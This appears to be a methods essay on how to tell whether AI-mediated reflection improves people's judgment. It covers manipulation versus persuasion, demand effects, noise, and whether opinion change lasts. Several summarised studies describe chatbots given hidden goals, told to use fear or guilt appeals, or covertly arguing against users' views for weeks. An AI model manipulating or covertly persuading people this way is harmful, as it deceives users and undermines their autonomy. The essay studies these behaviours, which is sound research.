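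Both manipulation and persuasion by reasons can improve a person's judgment or fail to, so knowing that reasons persuaded her doesn't settle whether her judgment improved. It may still be evidence that it did. If flattery moves 30 people in 100 towards a claim whether or not the claim is true, its success is no evidence about the claim. If an argument moves 40 in 100 when its conclusion is true and 20 when it is false, its success doubles the odds that the conclusion is true. Reasons deserve more trust than flattery to the extent that their success depends on whether their conclusions are true.

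### True statements, feelings and selected arguments

Some influence is hard to classify because everything the speaker offers is accurate or relevant. One form is paltering, or misleading people by selecting and arranging true statements. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tries to keep another person off a plane by telling them about real recent crashes. The listener may conclude that flying is dangerous. Checking a chatbot's claims one at a time will miss this, because each claim is true. Noggle's trickery account classifies it as manipulation because the speaker draws attention to a few crashes and away from the far larger number of safe flights. The obvious check is to tell the listener how many flights land safely and see whether they still want to stay at home.

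Manipulation can occur even when no fact is withheld. Gorin describes a doctor who tells a patient that 10% of people don't survive a treatment, knowing that she would have accepted it if he had said that 90% do. She could have worked out the second figure from the first, but her answer still depended on the wording. A researcher would therefore have to present the same odds both ways to detect the influence.

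Emotional appeals are difficult for a different reason. Graphic pictures of diseased lungs may tell a smoker nothing new, but they can make him take a known danger seriously. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that sound deliberation includes relevant emotion. Suppose the company shows the woman a film of the patient who has waited longest, exhausted after years of dialysis. The film moves her towards answer A, and what it is like to wait for a kidney is surely relevant. But if she sees no film of the younger patient, her sympathy may reflect the choice of subject more than the strength of the case. Noggle's standard is whether an emotion suits the situation. That is easy enough to apply to lung cancer, but with the kidney it requires knowing how much sympathy each patient deserves, which is much of what she is trying to decide. Filming both patients with equal care would remove the most obvious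 bias without requiring anyone to settle how much sympathy each deserves.

The last difficulty is choosing which sound arguments to show. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, describes Anna, who is defending a strongly pro-choice position on abortion to Bob. She knows some true facts about fetal development that would make Bob hesitate. She thinks he would be wrong to hesitate, so she doesn't mention them. Breakey calls this rational manipulation, and it has five conditions:

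1. Anna aims to persuade Bob of a claim.
2. She sincerely believes that the claim is true and justified.
3. She knows of accurate information that Bob might take as important evidence against it.
4. She deliberately leaves the information out because she fears it would mislead him.
5. Bob has no compelling reason to expect her to leave it out.

Anna could object that she gave Bob only good reasons for a true conclusion. Breakey replies that Bob would want to decide on all the evidence he considers relevant, and that Anna has taken part of the decision away from him. Her method also fails what he calls the sunlight test, since it works only if Bob doesn't know about it. The conditions allow some omissions. Anna may leave out weaker points when time is short, and nobody expects a salesperson or a courtroom lawyer to make the other side's case.

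Every reflection procedure involves a choice of this kind, because ten minutes is never long enough for all the arguments. If the company tells the woman that she is reading one side's best case, it isn't manipulating her in Breakey's sense, though her answer will still depend on which side she read. Telling her this removes much of the wrong done to her, but it doesn't make her second answer a better guide to what she would think after reading both sides.

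### What a before-and-after survey can record

These criteria concern the influencer, the process or the resulting view, and each group takes different evidence to check. Incentive, intent and disregard for reasons (Klenk's criterion) are facts about the influencer, which a researcher would look for in the training set-up and in how the system behaves when circumstances change. Trickery, pressure, covertness and the freedom to change course concern the process, so the researcher needs the conversation itself and some idea of what the person understood. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes rational persuasion as honest argument that leads people to authentically endorse their new beliefs, and checking for that also takes more than knowing what the beliefs are. Truth and harm concern the resulting view, which is all that a survey before and after the conversation records.

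Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, measured the process and the result separately. Their nine studies at Google DeepMind involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and covered public policy, investments and food supplements. Participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100, then either talked to a chatbot with a hidden goal or read cards that favoured one side. The researchers instructed some chatbots to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. They gave others the same kind of goal without those instructions, and told them not to deceive anyone. Participants then rated their opinion again and decided whether to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

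The researchers call their measure of success "persuasive" because a changed belief could come from either persuasion or manipulation. In the policy conversations, they also had a language model check each reply for eight manipulative tactics. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from chatbots told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the others. Both groups of chatbots changed more policy opinions than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other, so someone who saw only the opinion scores could not have told that one group was using manipulative tactics more than three times as often. On investments, the chatbots told to manipulate were better than the others at strengthening opinions people already leaned towards, but not at reversing opposing ones.

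## Shifts that are not changes of mind: demand, self-presentation, fatigue and noise

An opinion score can also move when nobody has changed their mind. The woman with the kidney question may switch to B because she thinks the company hopes she will, because B sounds kinder, because she is tired, or because her answers vary a little from one occasion to the next. The company can't learn anything from such a shift about the arguments she considered. But each cause shows up differently in the data, and researchers can design studies to remove most of these effects or at least measure their size.

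### Guessing what the researcher wants

Martin Orne argued in 1962 that people in experiments try to be good subjects by working out what the researcher expects and helping to confirm it. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because the treatment can reveal what the researcher expects. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, give the example of a man deciding how much of $10 to share with a stranger. His own preference is to give $4 whether or not the stranger knows that he is choosing. If the instructions mention that the stranger knows, the man guesses that the researcher hopes for generosity and gives $5. If they mention that the stranger doesn't know, he guesses that the researcher hopes for selfishness and gives nothing. The experiment then shows a $5 difference that is due entirely to demand.

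Their remedy is to create demand deliberately, in both directions, and see how far people move. Applied to the kidney question, it would work like this:

1. The company randomly assigns people either to read arguments for the younger patient or to watch an unrelated video.
2. Within each group, it tells a random half that it expects people who see these instructions to favour the younger patient more than they normally would. It tells the other half that it expects them to do so less.
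3. It averages the answers under each cue. If the cues are at least as strong as any hint the study already contained, the average free of demand lies between the two.
4. It combines the averages in the least and most favourable ways. The smallest possible effect is the readers' low average minus the video group's high one, and the largest is the readers' high average minus the video group's low one.

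Suppose people rate their support for the younger patient from 0 to 100. Without any cue, the readers average 58 and the video group 50, an apparent effect of 8 points. With the cues, the readers average 55 and 60, and the video group 48 and 51. The true effect is then between 55 − 51 = 4 and 60 − 48 = 12 points, so demand could explain up to half of the apparent effect. If the cues had instead moved the readers between 49 and 66 and the video group between 45 and 56, the bounds would be −7 and 21, and the arguments might have had no effect.

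The method fails if too many people do the opposite of what the researcher seems to want. To check for this, de Quidt and colleagues had people make the same choice twice, the second time after a strong cue. About 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% didn't move and 5% moved the other way. A weak cue may not outweigh the hints already in the study, but a strong one gives bounds too wide to be useful.

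The researchers tried weak and strong cues on about 19,000 participants in eleven tasks, which included sharing money, investing it and lying for profit. With the weak cue, they told participants whether they expected a higher or lower response. With the strong cue, they told participants that responding higher or lower would be doing them a favour. Responses to the upward and downward cues differed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations for the weak cue and 0.6 for the strong one, or about 3 and 15 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25. In one task, people alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes and earned a point for each pair of presses. Some received one cent per 100 points, and others received nothing for their score. The researchers estimated that pay raised scores by between 0.67 and 0.75 standard deviations using the weak cues, and by between 0.23 and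 1.21 using the strong ones. Even at the lowest of these estimates, people worked harder for money.

Most of these tasks involved real money, whereas participants lose nothing by giving a false answer about politics. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, therefore repeated five well-known political science experiments in surveys of more than 12,000 people. In one, participants read about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally, and some versions of the article stressed the group's right to free speech. Telling a random group of participants what the researchers expected to find did not change the results. Even paying people to give the expected answers changed the results in only some of the experiments, and not on average. Mummolo and Peterson point out that participants in such surveys see only one version of the material and have no researcher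 in the room to take hints from.

Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, also checked whether participants had understood the cue. In their first experiment, people divided a dollar with a stranger. Among those given the upward cue, 57% thought the researchers predicted large gifts, compared with 7% of those given the downward cue. Yet the two groups gave almost the same amount, averaging 35 cents and 31 cents. The second experiment asked participants to imagine being a vet who infects animals to develop cures that will save others. The cues again changed what participants thought the researchers expected, but did not significantly affect whether participants chose to quit. Across all three experiments, with 2,252 participants, Woodley and colleagues conclude that demand effects were unlikely to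 exceed 0.20 standard deviations.

*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combines 252 results from 52 studies and finds a small average effect of 0.21 standard deviations in the expected direction, but the effect in a new study could plausibly fall anywhere from −0.46 to 0.89. Woodley and colleagues note that most of these studies tested students in person, and that the effects were smaller online. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* (Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues, 2024), the researchers acted as a dishonest experimenter might, using strong cues to push the treatment and control groups in opposite directions. They could not erase or reverse any well-established effect, but in large online samples they could produce a significant effect where none should exist.

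De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review this literature in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* They conclude that demand probably has a limited effect, that good design is normally enough to address it, and that bounding works well when doubts remain.

### When the purpose is obvious

Well-designed experiments usually hide the hypothesis from participants. Winichakul and colleagues cite a survey of published economics experiments in which the vast majority did so. In an earlier review, *Experimenter Demand Effects*, Vesterlund acknowledges that such precautions probably help explain why researchers have found so little demand. A reflection study can't hide its hypothesis, because participants answer a question, get ten minutes of arguments and then answer the same question again, so anyone can see what the study is for.

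Mummolo and Peterson told people the hypothesis and it made no difference, so knowing a study's purpose may not be enough to change an answer. The third experiment by Woodley and colleagues comes closest to a reflection study, because participants rated their warmth towards people who shared their politics both before and after seeing flashing images that supposedly made people feel warmer or colder. The average change was less than a quarter of a point on a 100-point scale in every group. But 70% of the group told to expect more warmth thought the images would have no effect on the average person, so they had little reason to pretend that the images had worked. An argument about kidneys gives people a much more believable reason to change their minds, and changing may also seem a polite way to show that they were listening.

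The reassuring results therefore seem to apply to a reflection study that only lets people answer again, but less well to one in which a chatbot ends by asking whether the conversation has changed how the person sees things. That question resembles the strong cue, which shifted people's responses in the experiments by de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth. Demand can also push responses the opposite way on subjects people care about. Woodley and colleagues describe a study in which habitual players of violent video games played down their aggression when they thought the researchers wanted to link it to the games.

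Participants may also change or keep an answer because of how it makes them look, without favoring either option. Someone who wants to seem open-minded may change her answer whichever one she gave first, and someone who wants to seem consistent may keep an answer she no longer believes. If ten people in 100 switch from A to B to look open-minded and another ten switch from B to A, the average stays the same although a fifth of the group has changed answers. Researchers would not detect this by varying cues about which answer they expect. They could instead tell some participants that most people are expected to change their answer and tell others that most are expected to keep it, then compare how many change. Benjamin and colleagues used a related check when they invited people to revise choices that were already consistent.

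In the experiment by Li and colleagues, people who talked to the chatbot had reason to think the researchers hoped they would reconsider. People who reflected alone in writing had much the same reason, but people who watched the irrelevant video did not. The chatbot's advantage over solitary writing, about 7 percentage points, is therefore a safer estimate of the conversation's own effect than its advantage over the video.

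### Giving the answer that looks good

Social desirability is the tendency to give answers that make a person look decent, whether or not the researcher wants those answers. Reflection can strengthen it by making people more aware of how an answer sounds. Suppose the woman prefers to give the kidney to the younger patient, and the chatbot mentions that some people regard this as discrimination against the old. She may switch to A even though she hasn't changed her mind about what a hospital should do. One sign of this is that the shift shrinks or disappears when nobody can connect the answer to her.

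The simplest remedy is anonymity. The company can give her a random code to match her two answers without knowing who she is. Evidence on how much this helps is mixed. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth cite two studies in which the degree of anonymity changed how generous people were, and a third that found little effect. They also cite the economist George Loewenstein's suggestion that the anonymity procedure in one of these studies may itself have created demand. People could easily infer from elaborate secrecy that the researcher expects them to be selfish.

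Indirect questions go further, because no individual answer reveals that person's view. In a list experiment, a random half of the participants see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "Older patients should have a lower priority for organs." If the averages are 1.9 and 2.2, about 30% of people agree with the sensitive statement. In another method, each participant flips a coin in private, says yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If 60% of people say yes, about 50 points come from those who got heads. The other 10 come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 20% of people agree.

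Suppose that 15% of people agree with the sensitive statement when asked directly after the reflection procedure, compared with 30% after a control task. If a list experiment finds 30% in both groups, the procedure has probably changed what people are willing to say rather than what they think. However, a list experiment gives only an imprecise group average, so it needs many participants and can't show which of them changed.

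Researchers can sometimes identify the people who care most about appearances by checking their answers against public records. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) reports a field experiment during the 2024 American elections in which participants might have exaggerated their political shift to please the researchers. Voting records identified the 28% of participants who said that they had voted but hadn't. If a wish to look good had produced the shift, it should have been larger among these people, but it was nearly the same as among the other participants. This counts against that explanation, although someone can lie about voting and still be honest about policy. Public records can't verify opinions about kidneys, but a researcher studying those opinions could add a question whose answer records can check.

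### Answering while tired

A tired person looks for the answer that takes the least thought. She may repeat her last answer, pick whichever option comes first or judge by only one feature. Participants in a reflection study may be more tired when they give their second answer, so fatigue can look like an effect of reflection.

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) gives direct evidence of this in people who label text for AI training. It followed three annotators through successive batches and counted how many times in a row each chose the same label. The average run grew from 1.4–1.5 labels in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 by the sixth or seventh batch, with a clear rise for two of the three annotators. Runs of five or more also became more common, mostly in the batches where agreement between the annotators fell most steeply. This fall in agreement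 makes fatigue a more likely explanation, whereas longer runs alone could mean that later batches contained more texts of one kind. Three people are too few to show how common the pattern is.

*Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) says that repetition makes fatigue worse, and suggests randomising the order of items so that similar ones are less likely to follow each other. Random order also keeps the same question from always being answered when people are tired. It can't remove fatigue from a comparison of first and second answers, because the second answer always comes later. For that, the company needs a control group that spends the same ten minutes on an unrelated but similarly tiring task and then answers again. A video is probably less tiring than ten minutes of argument, so using one as the control task may leave some of the fatigue in the estimate.

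Response times offer a further check. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) logged how long each annotator spent on 60 pairs of stories and whether their pace changed during the work. The annotators' median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. The study kept the answers of one suspiciously fast annotator because this person was a professional reader who worked at a steady pace, and because leaving the answers out changed the overall results by less than two percentage points. A steady pace is better evidence of attention than a slow one. In a reflection study, people will be quicker the second time because they have already read the options, so it is useful to compare their times with those for the control group's second answers.

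### Noise that looks like moderation

Random variation adds no bias to a group's average, but it can create a convincing pattern among people who began with extreme answers. Suppose people rate their support for the younger patient from 0 to 100 on two days, with nothing in between to change their views. The average is 50 both times, and the two sets of answers have the same spread. Their correlation, the retest reliability, is 0.7. The expected second answer is then

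expected second answer = mean + reliability × (first answer − mean).

For people who first answered 90, this gives an average of 50 + 0.7 × 40 = 78 on the second day, a drop of 12 points although nobody has changed their mind. By the same arithmetic, people who first answered 10 average 22. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. An answer of 90 combines a person's usual view with the accidents of the moment, such as her mood or how she read the question. Some people who answer 90 usually hold that view, but more of them are people with milder views who happened to answer high than people with stronger views who happened to answer low. The accidents are different on the second day, so the group's average falls.

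A researcher who gave these people a balanced briefing between the two days might report that it had moderated the extremists on both sides. Two checks would expose the mistake. The first is to compare the spread of the whole group's answers on the two days. It hasn't shrunk, because some people near the middle have moved outwards. The second is to sort people by their second answer instead of their first. Those who end at 90 started at 78 on average, so the same data also seem to show people becoming more extreme.

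A randomised control group removes the problem, since its extreme members regress as well. If people who started at 90 average 74 after the briefing and 78 after the control task, the briefing accounts for 4 points of the 16-point drop. Without a control group, a researcher can ask the question twice before the briefing, use the first answer to pick out the extreme group and measure change from the second. The researcher can also reduce regression by measuring more reliably. Averaging three equally good versions of the question raises reliability from 0.7 to 0.875 if their random errors are independent. People who first averaged 90 should then fall only to 85.

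Answers are also noisier when preferences are weak. In the small retest reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants who had first called one AI answer much better preferred it again in 34 of 46 comparisons (73.9%). When they had called it only slightly better, they did so in 17 of 29 (58.6%). The researchers therefore tested their models only on the stronger preferences. A company studying reflection could also record preference strength, because a switch away from a slight preference is weak evidence that anything between the two answers caused it.

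### Whether asking twice changes the answer

Most of these designs ask each person the same question twice, and researchers disagree about how the repetition affects the answers. People may stick to their first answer to seem consistent, which would hide real change, or they may take the second question as an invitation to revise, which would exaggerate it.

McDonald and Hanmer (2023), in *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments*, found that asking people for their opinion both before and after an argument exaggerated the argument's effect. Some participants gave an opinion, read an argument and gave their opinion again. Others answered only once, with or without reading the argument first. The policy was to let the American government negotiate drug prices, and the argument was that this could limit access to new drugs. Among people who answered once,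 support was about 95% without the argument and 72% with it, a difference of 23 percentage points. Among people who answered twice, support fell by 51 points, to 42%. In a similar experiment on making Washington, D.C., a state, an argument about corruption reduced support by 2.2 points in the single-answer design and 9.2 in the repeated one, although that difference was only marginally significant. McDonald and Hanmer suggest that some people like to agree, and that others assume nobody would ask the same question twice, so they say what they think of the argument instead.

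Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, found that asking people twice usually reduced the estimated effect. They ran six experiments on each of three samples, 13,163 people in all, and randomly varied whether participants answered once or twice. The estimated effect was smaller with two answers in 16 of the 18 comparisons, though many of the differences were not statistically significant. In one sample, telling people that foreign aid takes up about 1% of the federal budget raised support by 11.1 points when they answered once and by 6.8 when they answered twice. An earlier study by Clifford, Sheagley and Piston had found no bias either way. Jordan and colleagues still recommend asking twice in most cases, because accounting for a person's first answer removes much of the noise from the second.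 Clifford and colleagues estimate that detecting an effect of 0.20 standard deviations takes about 1,000 people who answer once but only 200 to 600 who answer twice.

A likely explanation for the disagreement is that the teams made different comparisons. Everyone who answered repeatedly in McDonald and Hanmer's experiments also read the arguments, so a general readiness to revise counted as part of the arguments' effect. In three of the experiments by Jordan and colleagues, a control group also answered twice, which largely cancelled out any such readiness. The other three varied only the wording of a question and gave people no argument to react to. The time between the questions is unlikely to explain the disagreement. McDonald and Hanmer asked theirs close together, but Jordan and colleagues varied the gap and found the method suitable even for very short surveys.

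Reflection studies often resemble McDonald and Hanmer's design, in which the same question is repeated right after an argument, so exaggerated effects are the greater worry. A control group that answers twice removes part of the exaggeration. A design that Richard Solomon proposed in 1949 can show whether the first question also changes how people respond to the arguments. Half the participants answer before and after, and half answer only afterwards. Within each half, a random group goes through the reflection procedure while the rest do a control task. Suppose that among people who answer once, support is 50 after the control task and 56 after the procedure, while among people who answer twice, it ends at 51 and 60. The procedure then has an effect of 6 points by itself and 9 when a first question precedes it. The company can report the 6 points as the effect on opinion and still use the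 people who answered twice to see who moved.

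## Whether the new judgment lasts

Most of the experiments described so far repeated the same question within minutes. The company could instead wait a month and ask the woman the kidney question a third time. If she still picks B, that seems to count in favour of B, because a tired afternoon, a wish to please the company or a chatbot's nagging should no longer affect her.

The argument for this test is that views people form by weighing reasons are more likely both to last and to be improvements than views they pick up in other ways. A new judgment that lasts is therefore more likely to be an improvement than one that fades. The claim about lasting comes from the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion that the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s. It distinguishes people who think carefully about the arguments in a message from people who rely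 on cues, such as the speaker's appeal or the number of arguments. Both may change their minds, but the model predicts that the careful thinkers will keep the new view longer, because they have connected it to other things they know.

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) infer that if a change lasts for weeks after a conversation, people accepted the arguments and weren't just going along with them. That is reasonable, since someone who only wanted to please a researcher has little reason to keep it up weeks later in a separate survey. But a lasting change shows only that people really changed their minds. Whether their new judgment is better depends on their reasons and how well they weighed them.

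### Measuring how much remains

Researchers summarise persistence with the retention ratio:

retention ratio = effect at follow-up ÷ effect measured immediately.

Each effect is a difference from a control group. If support for the younger patient is 10 points higher than in the control group right after people read the arguments, and 4 points higher a month later, the ratio of the later effect to the first is 0.4. The share of readers who kept their new view can't be worked out from this ratio, because it would be 0.4 whether every reader kept 40% of the change or 40% of readers kept all of it and the rest kept none.

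The ratio can also look more exact than it is. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (Mahjabin and Baten, 2026) reports a ratio of 1.02 after 14 days. In this experiment with 400 people, a chatbot explained intellectual humility, the recognition that one's beliefs may be mistaken, then asked participants to apply the idea to particular situations and think of their own examples. A control group spent the same time on an unrelated conversation. Relative to that group, participants rated themselves about 0.19 points humbler on a seven-point scale, both immediately and two weeks later. Given the margin of error, the later effect could have been anywhere from half to one and a half times the original. In standard deviations, the effect fell from 0.46 to 0.41, which would make the ratio 0.89.

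Even a ratio of 1 would be hard to interpret, because participants rated their own humility after a lesson on what humble people think. They could have remembered the lesson for two weeks without becoming more willing to admit a mistake.

### Ten months after an argument

The longest follow-up of persuasive conversations with AI is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, then had a text conversation, with a median length of 14 minutes, with either an AI system or a person who tried to persuade them. They didn't know which it was. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey participants to champion debaters and professional canvassers. In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations, the researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants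 again. Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, so about 15% of it remained. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, or about 5% of the original, and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Much of the loss may come early, since the 2025 study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that 36–42% of the effect remained after one month.

AI's estimated effect didn't fade faster than the humans', which is weak evidence against the elaboration likelihood model. The model might lead us to expect faster fading for AI because the AI systems replied almost instantly with messages averaging 294 words, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that such long, rapid messages may leave people less opportunity to criticise what they read. The evidence is weak partly because, within the margins of error,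 the ratio could be between about 0.03 and 0.26 for AI and anything up to 0.26 for humans, so either effect could have faded faster. People also had up to four minutes to reply to each message, which is long enough to think about 294 words.

The researchers found no lasting effect on behaviour. In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI system raised the average gift by 21 pence relative to a control group, and talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and no longer detected either effect.

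### After a weekend of deliberation

If weighing reasons makes views last, the changes produced by a deliberative poll should last, because participants spend a whole weekend on arguments from both sides. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, followed the participants in America in One Room, the 2019 event in Dallas, and its control group for over a year. They averaged each person's answers to the 26 most polarised policy questions into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). Over the weekend, participants moved to the right on the economy and to the left on immigration, the environment, health care and foreign policy, and the two parties' supporters moved closer together on most of the 26 questions. Ten months later, the scores had returned most of the way to their original levels. Some difference remained, but it largely disappeared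 when compared with the control group's changes over the same period.

Fishkin and colleagues suggest that the reversal happened because memories fade, people return to their usual friends and media, and new events bring one-sided accounts of the same issues. These participants went home to a bitter presidential campaign. The researchers also argue that the reversal doesn't matter for the poll's main purpose of finding out what the public thinks while the arguments are fresh. That is a fair defence of deliberative polls, but it makes persistence less useful as a test. If good judgments usually fade when people go home, persistence is evidence of good judgment only if bad judgments fade even more often.

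Participants' interest in politics lasted better than their opinions. Ten months later they were more likely than the control group to say they were following the campaign closely and that their political opinions were worth listening to. They were also better at naming the party that controlled each house of Congress. This last difference appeared only after the weekend, so they had presumably been learning on their own. Shortly before the 2020 election, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points among participants and by 3.8 in the control group.

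It is hard to say how much of that difference the weekend caused. Fishkin and colleagues estimate that the shift in policy opinions made participants about 2 percentage points more likely to vote for Biden, which is only a small part of the roughly 12 points of support that the gap between the two leads represents. The difference in background between the two groups stayed much the same from survey to survey, which is evidence against uneven dropout as the cause, but self-selection could still account for part of the gap. In any case, greater interest in politics doesn't show that the conclusions participants had reached about immigration by the end of the weekend were right.

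A later online event shows a similar effect on voting. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) describes 962 Americans who discussed climate and energy in 2021. A year later, participants who considered climate an important issue were more likely than other participants to want Democrats to control Congress. The control group showed hardly any such connection. For crime, which the event hadn't covered, the connection was similar in both groups. Participants may have learned to connect their priorities with their votes, which could happen even if their opinions on particular climate policies had drifted back.

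The organisers of an online event about election rules report more durable changes in opinion. For its *America in One Room* follow-up on democratic reform, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab questioned more than 500 participants and a control group about three months after the event. The table gives the percentage who took each position, and the last column gives the share of the weekend's change that remained after three months. Ranked-choice voting lets people list candidates in order of preference.

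| Position | Before | Just after | Three months later | Share of change kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the vote to people with felony convictions when they leave prison | 50 | 65 | 58 | 0.53 |
| Oppose letting party representatives challenge voters' eligibility | 49 | 72 | 59 | 0.43 |
| Use ranked-choice voting in congressional primaries | 44 | 53 | 49 | 0.56 |
| Audit a random sample of ballots after every election | 57 | 64 | 64 | 1.00 |
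| Make each state's chief electoral officer non-partisan | 49 | 54 | 54 | 1.00 |

These shares only approximate retention ratios because they leave out the control group's changes. A larger problem is that the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab discusses only policy proposals on which a significant change remained after three months. Since proposals on which opinion reverted are missing, the table shows that some changes lasted, but not how much of the average change lasted. These opinions may have held up better than those from 2019 because the wait was shorter. The subject may also have mattered, if participants heard less about election rules than about immigration once they were home.

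### Corrections that fade

Policy questions have no agreed answer, so a change of opinion that fades might have been a mistake in the first place. Myths about psychology allow a more direct check because they are known to be false. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, Corbett and Tangen (2025) recruited 375 people who believed at least one such myth, such as that we use only 10% of our brains, and focused on the one each person believed most strongly. One group discussed the myth with a chatbot that presented evidence against it, another read a textbook-style passage, and a control group chatted with AI about something unrelated.

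Among people who completed every survey, average belief in the chatbot group fell from 91 to 52 on a 100-point scale and was 57 two months later. That left 34 points of the original 39-point drop, but belief in the control group also fell, from 89 to 85 immediately and to 75 after two months. Relative to the control group, the chatbot's effect shrank from about 35 points to 20, a retention ratio of 0.58. The passage's effect shrank from about 27 points to 13, a ratio of 0.47. Regression to the mean is a likely reason for the control group's decline, because the researchers had selected each person's most extreme answer. It would appear mainly after people had forgotten that answer.

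Corbett and Tangen conclude that the chatbot's advantage over the passage shrank over time. They estimate it at 9.8 points immediately, 12.2 after ten days and 8.1 after two months, when it was no longer statistically significant. But the drop from 9.8 to 8.1 is well within the margin of error. Among people who completed every survey, the difference in average scores was about 8 points at both the start and the end, so the advantage may not have shrunk at all.

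Every shift away from these myths was an improvement, yet about half of the effect disappeared within two months. A company that kept only lasting changes would discard many good ones. It could recover some of them by finding out why a judgment faded. Suppose the woman chose B after learning how many more years the younger patient would gain, but chooses A again a month later. The company can remind her of the figure. If she returns to B, she had probably forgotten it, although the reminder also hints at the answer the company expects. If she remembers the figure and still prefers A, she has reconsidered.

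### One-sided influence that lasts

Conversely, a judgment may last without being an improvement. Lyu and colleagues built two chatbots with fixed, opposed moral outlooks. One always reasoned from moral rules, such as the rule against harming people. The other always reasoned from consequences and favoured whatever produced the most well-being overall. They gave 124 people 20 moral dilemmas three times. Participants first answered alone, then a week later after discussing each dilemma with one of the chatbots, and then alone again two weeks after that. From the answers, the researchers estimated how strongly each person was inclined to follow rules and, separately, to maximise good consequences.

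Each chatbot strengthened the inclination it argued for. Two weeks later, people who had talked to the rule-based chatbot kept 72% of the increase, and those who had talked to the other kept 81%. Because the experiment had no untreated group, these figures include any change that would have happened anyway. Using each group as the comparison for the other gives 57% and 83% instead. Participants may also have remembered some of their earlier answers.

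In half of the dilemmas, following the rule and getting the best outcome required opposite answers. In these dilemmas, if one chatbot moved people towards the right answer, the other moved people away from it, yet much of both shifts lasted. The participants may have thought carefully about what they heard, as the elaboration likelihood model would suggest, but each heard only one side. Careful thought about one side's reasons can produce a firm view that the other side's reasons would have changed.

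*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an effect that hadn't faded after two weeks. About 50 people discussed moral judgments with a chatbot that tried to move them in a chosen direction, and also talked to a neutral one. On an index of movement in the intended direction, the persuasive chatbot scored 0.107 higher than the neutral one immediately afterward and 0.128 higher two weeks later. The later difference was only just statistically significant, so the apparent growth may be chance.

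Over a longer period, one-sided influence did fade. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this with 4,423 people using a chatbot they had built. Whenever social media's effect on mental health came up, the chatbot was instructed to argue that it is good for a randomly chosen group and to give everyone else both sides. The researchers also paid participants to discuss the subject. The one-sided group's attitudes were 0.168 standard deviations more favourable to social media at the time and 0.101 three weeks later, a difference 60% as large. About nine weeks after the researchers removed the instructions, the difference was 0.03 and no longer significant. The effect lasted longer on the belief that scientists consider social media harmful. After eight weeks, the one-sided group was still less inclined to agree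 with this, and more than half of the original difference remained.

Comparing these results with the myth experiment gives some support for using persistence as a test. Correcting a known falsehood had a retention ratio of 0.58 after two months, while the one-sided case for social media had a ratio of about 0.16 after nine weeks. But the topics, the chatbots and the sizes of the first effects all differed. A fairer experiment would use one chatbot and one question with a known answer, and randomly assign people to hear the case for the true answer or for a false one. If 60% of the people moved to the true answer still held it two months later, compared with 40% of those moved to the false one, the test would have a diagnostic value of 1.5. If the odds that a change was an improvement were even to begin with, seeing it last would raise them to 3 to 2.

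### Small doses in ordinary use

The main experiment by Velez and colleagues tested whether repetition in everyday chatbot use could build up a lasting change in people's opinions of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. After people had spent four weeks getting used to the chatbot, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's existing view of basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, whereas the one open conversation moved them by 0.36.

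Low exposure is part of the explanation. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Adjusting for the share of people the chatbot had argued with doubled the estimated effect to 0.068, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats suggested more openings received over twice as many covert arguments as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The covert arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

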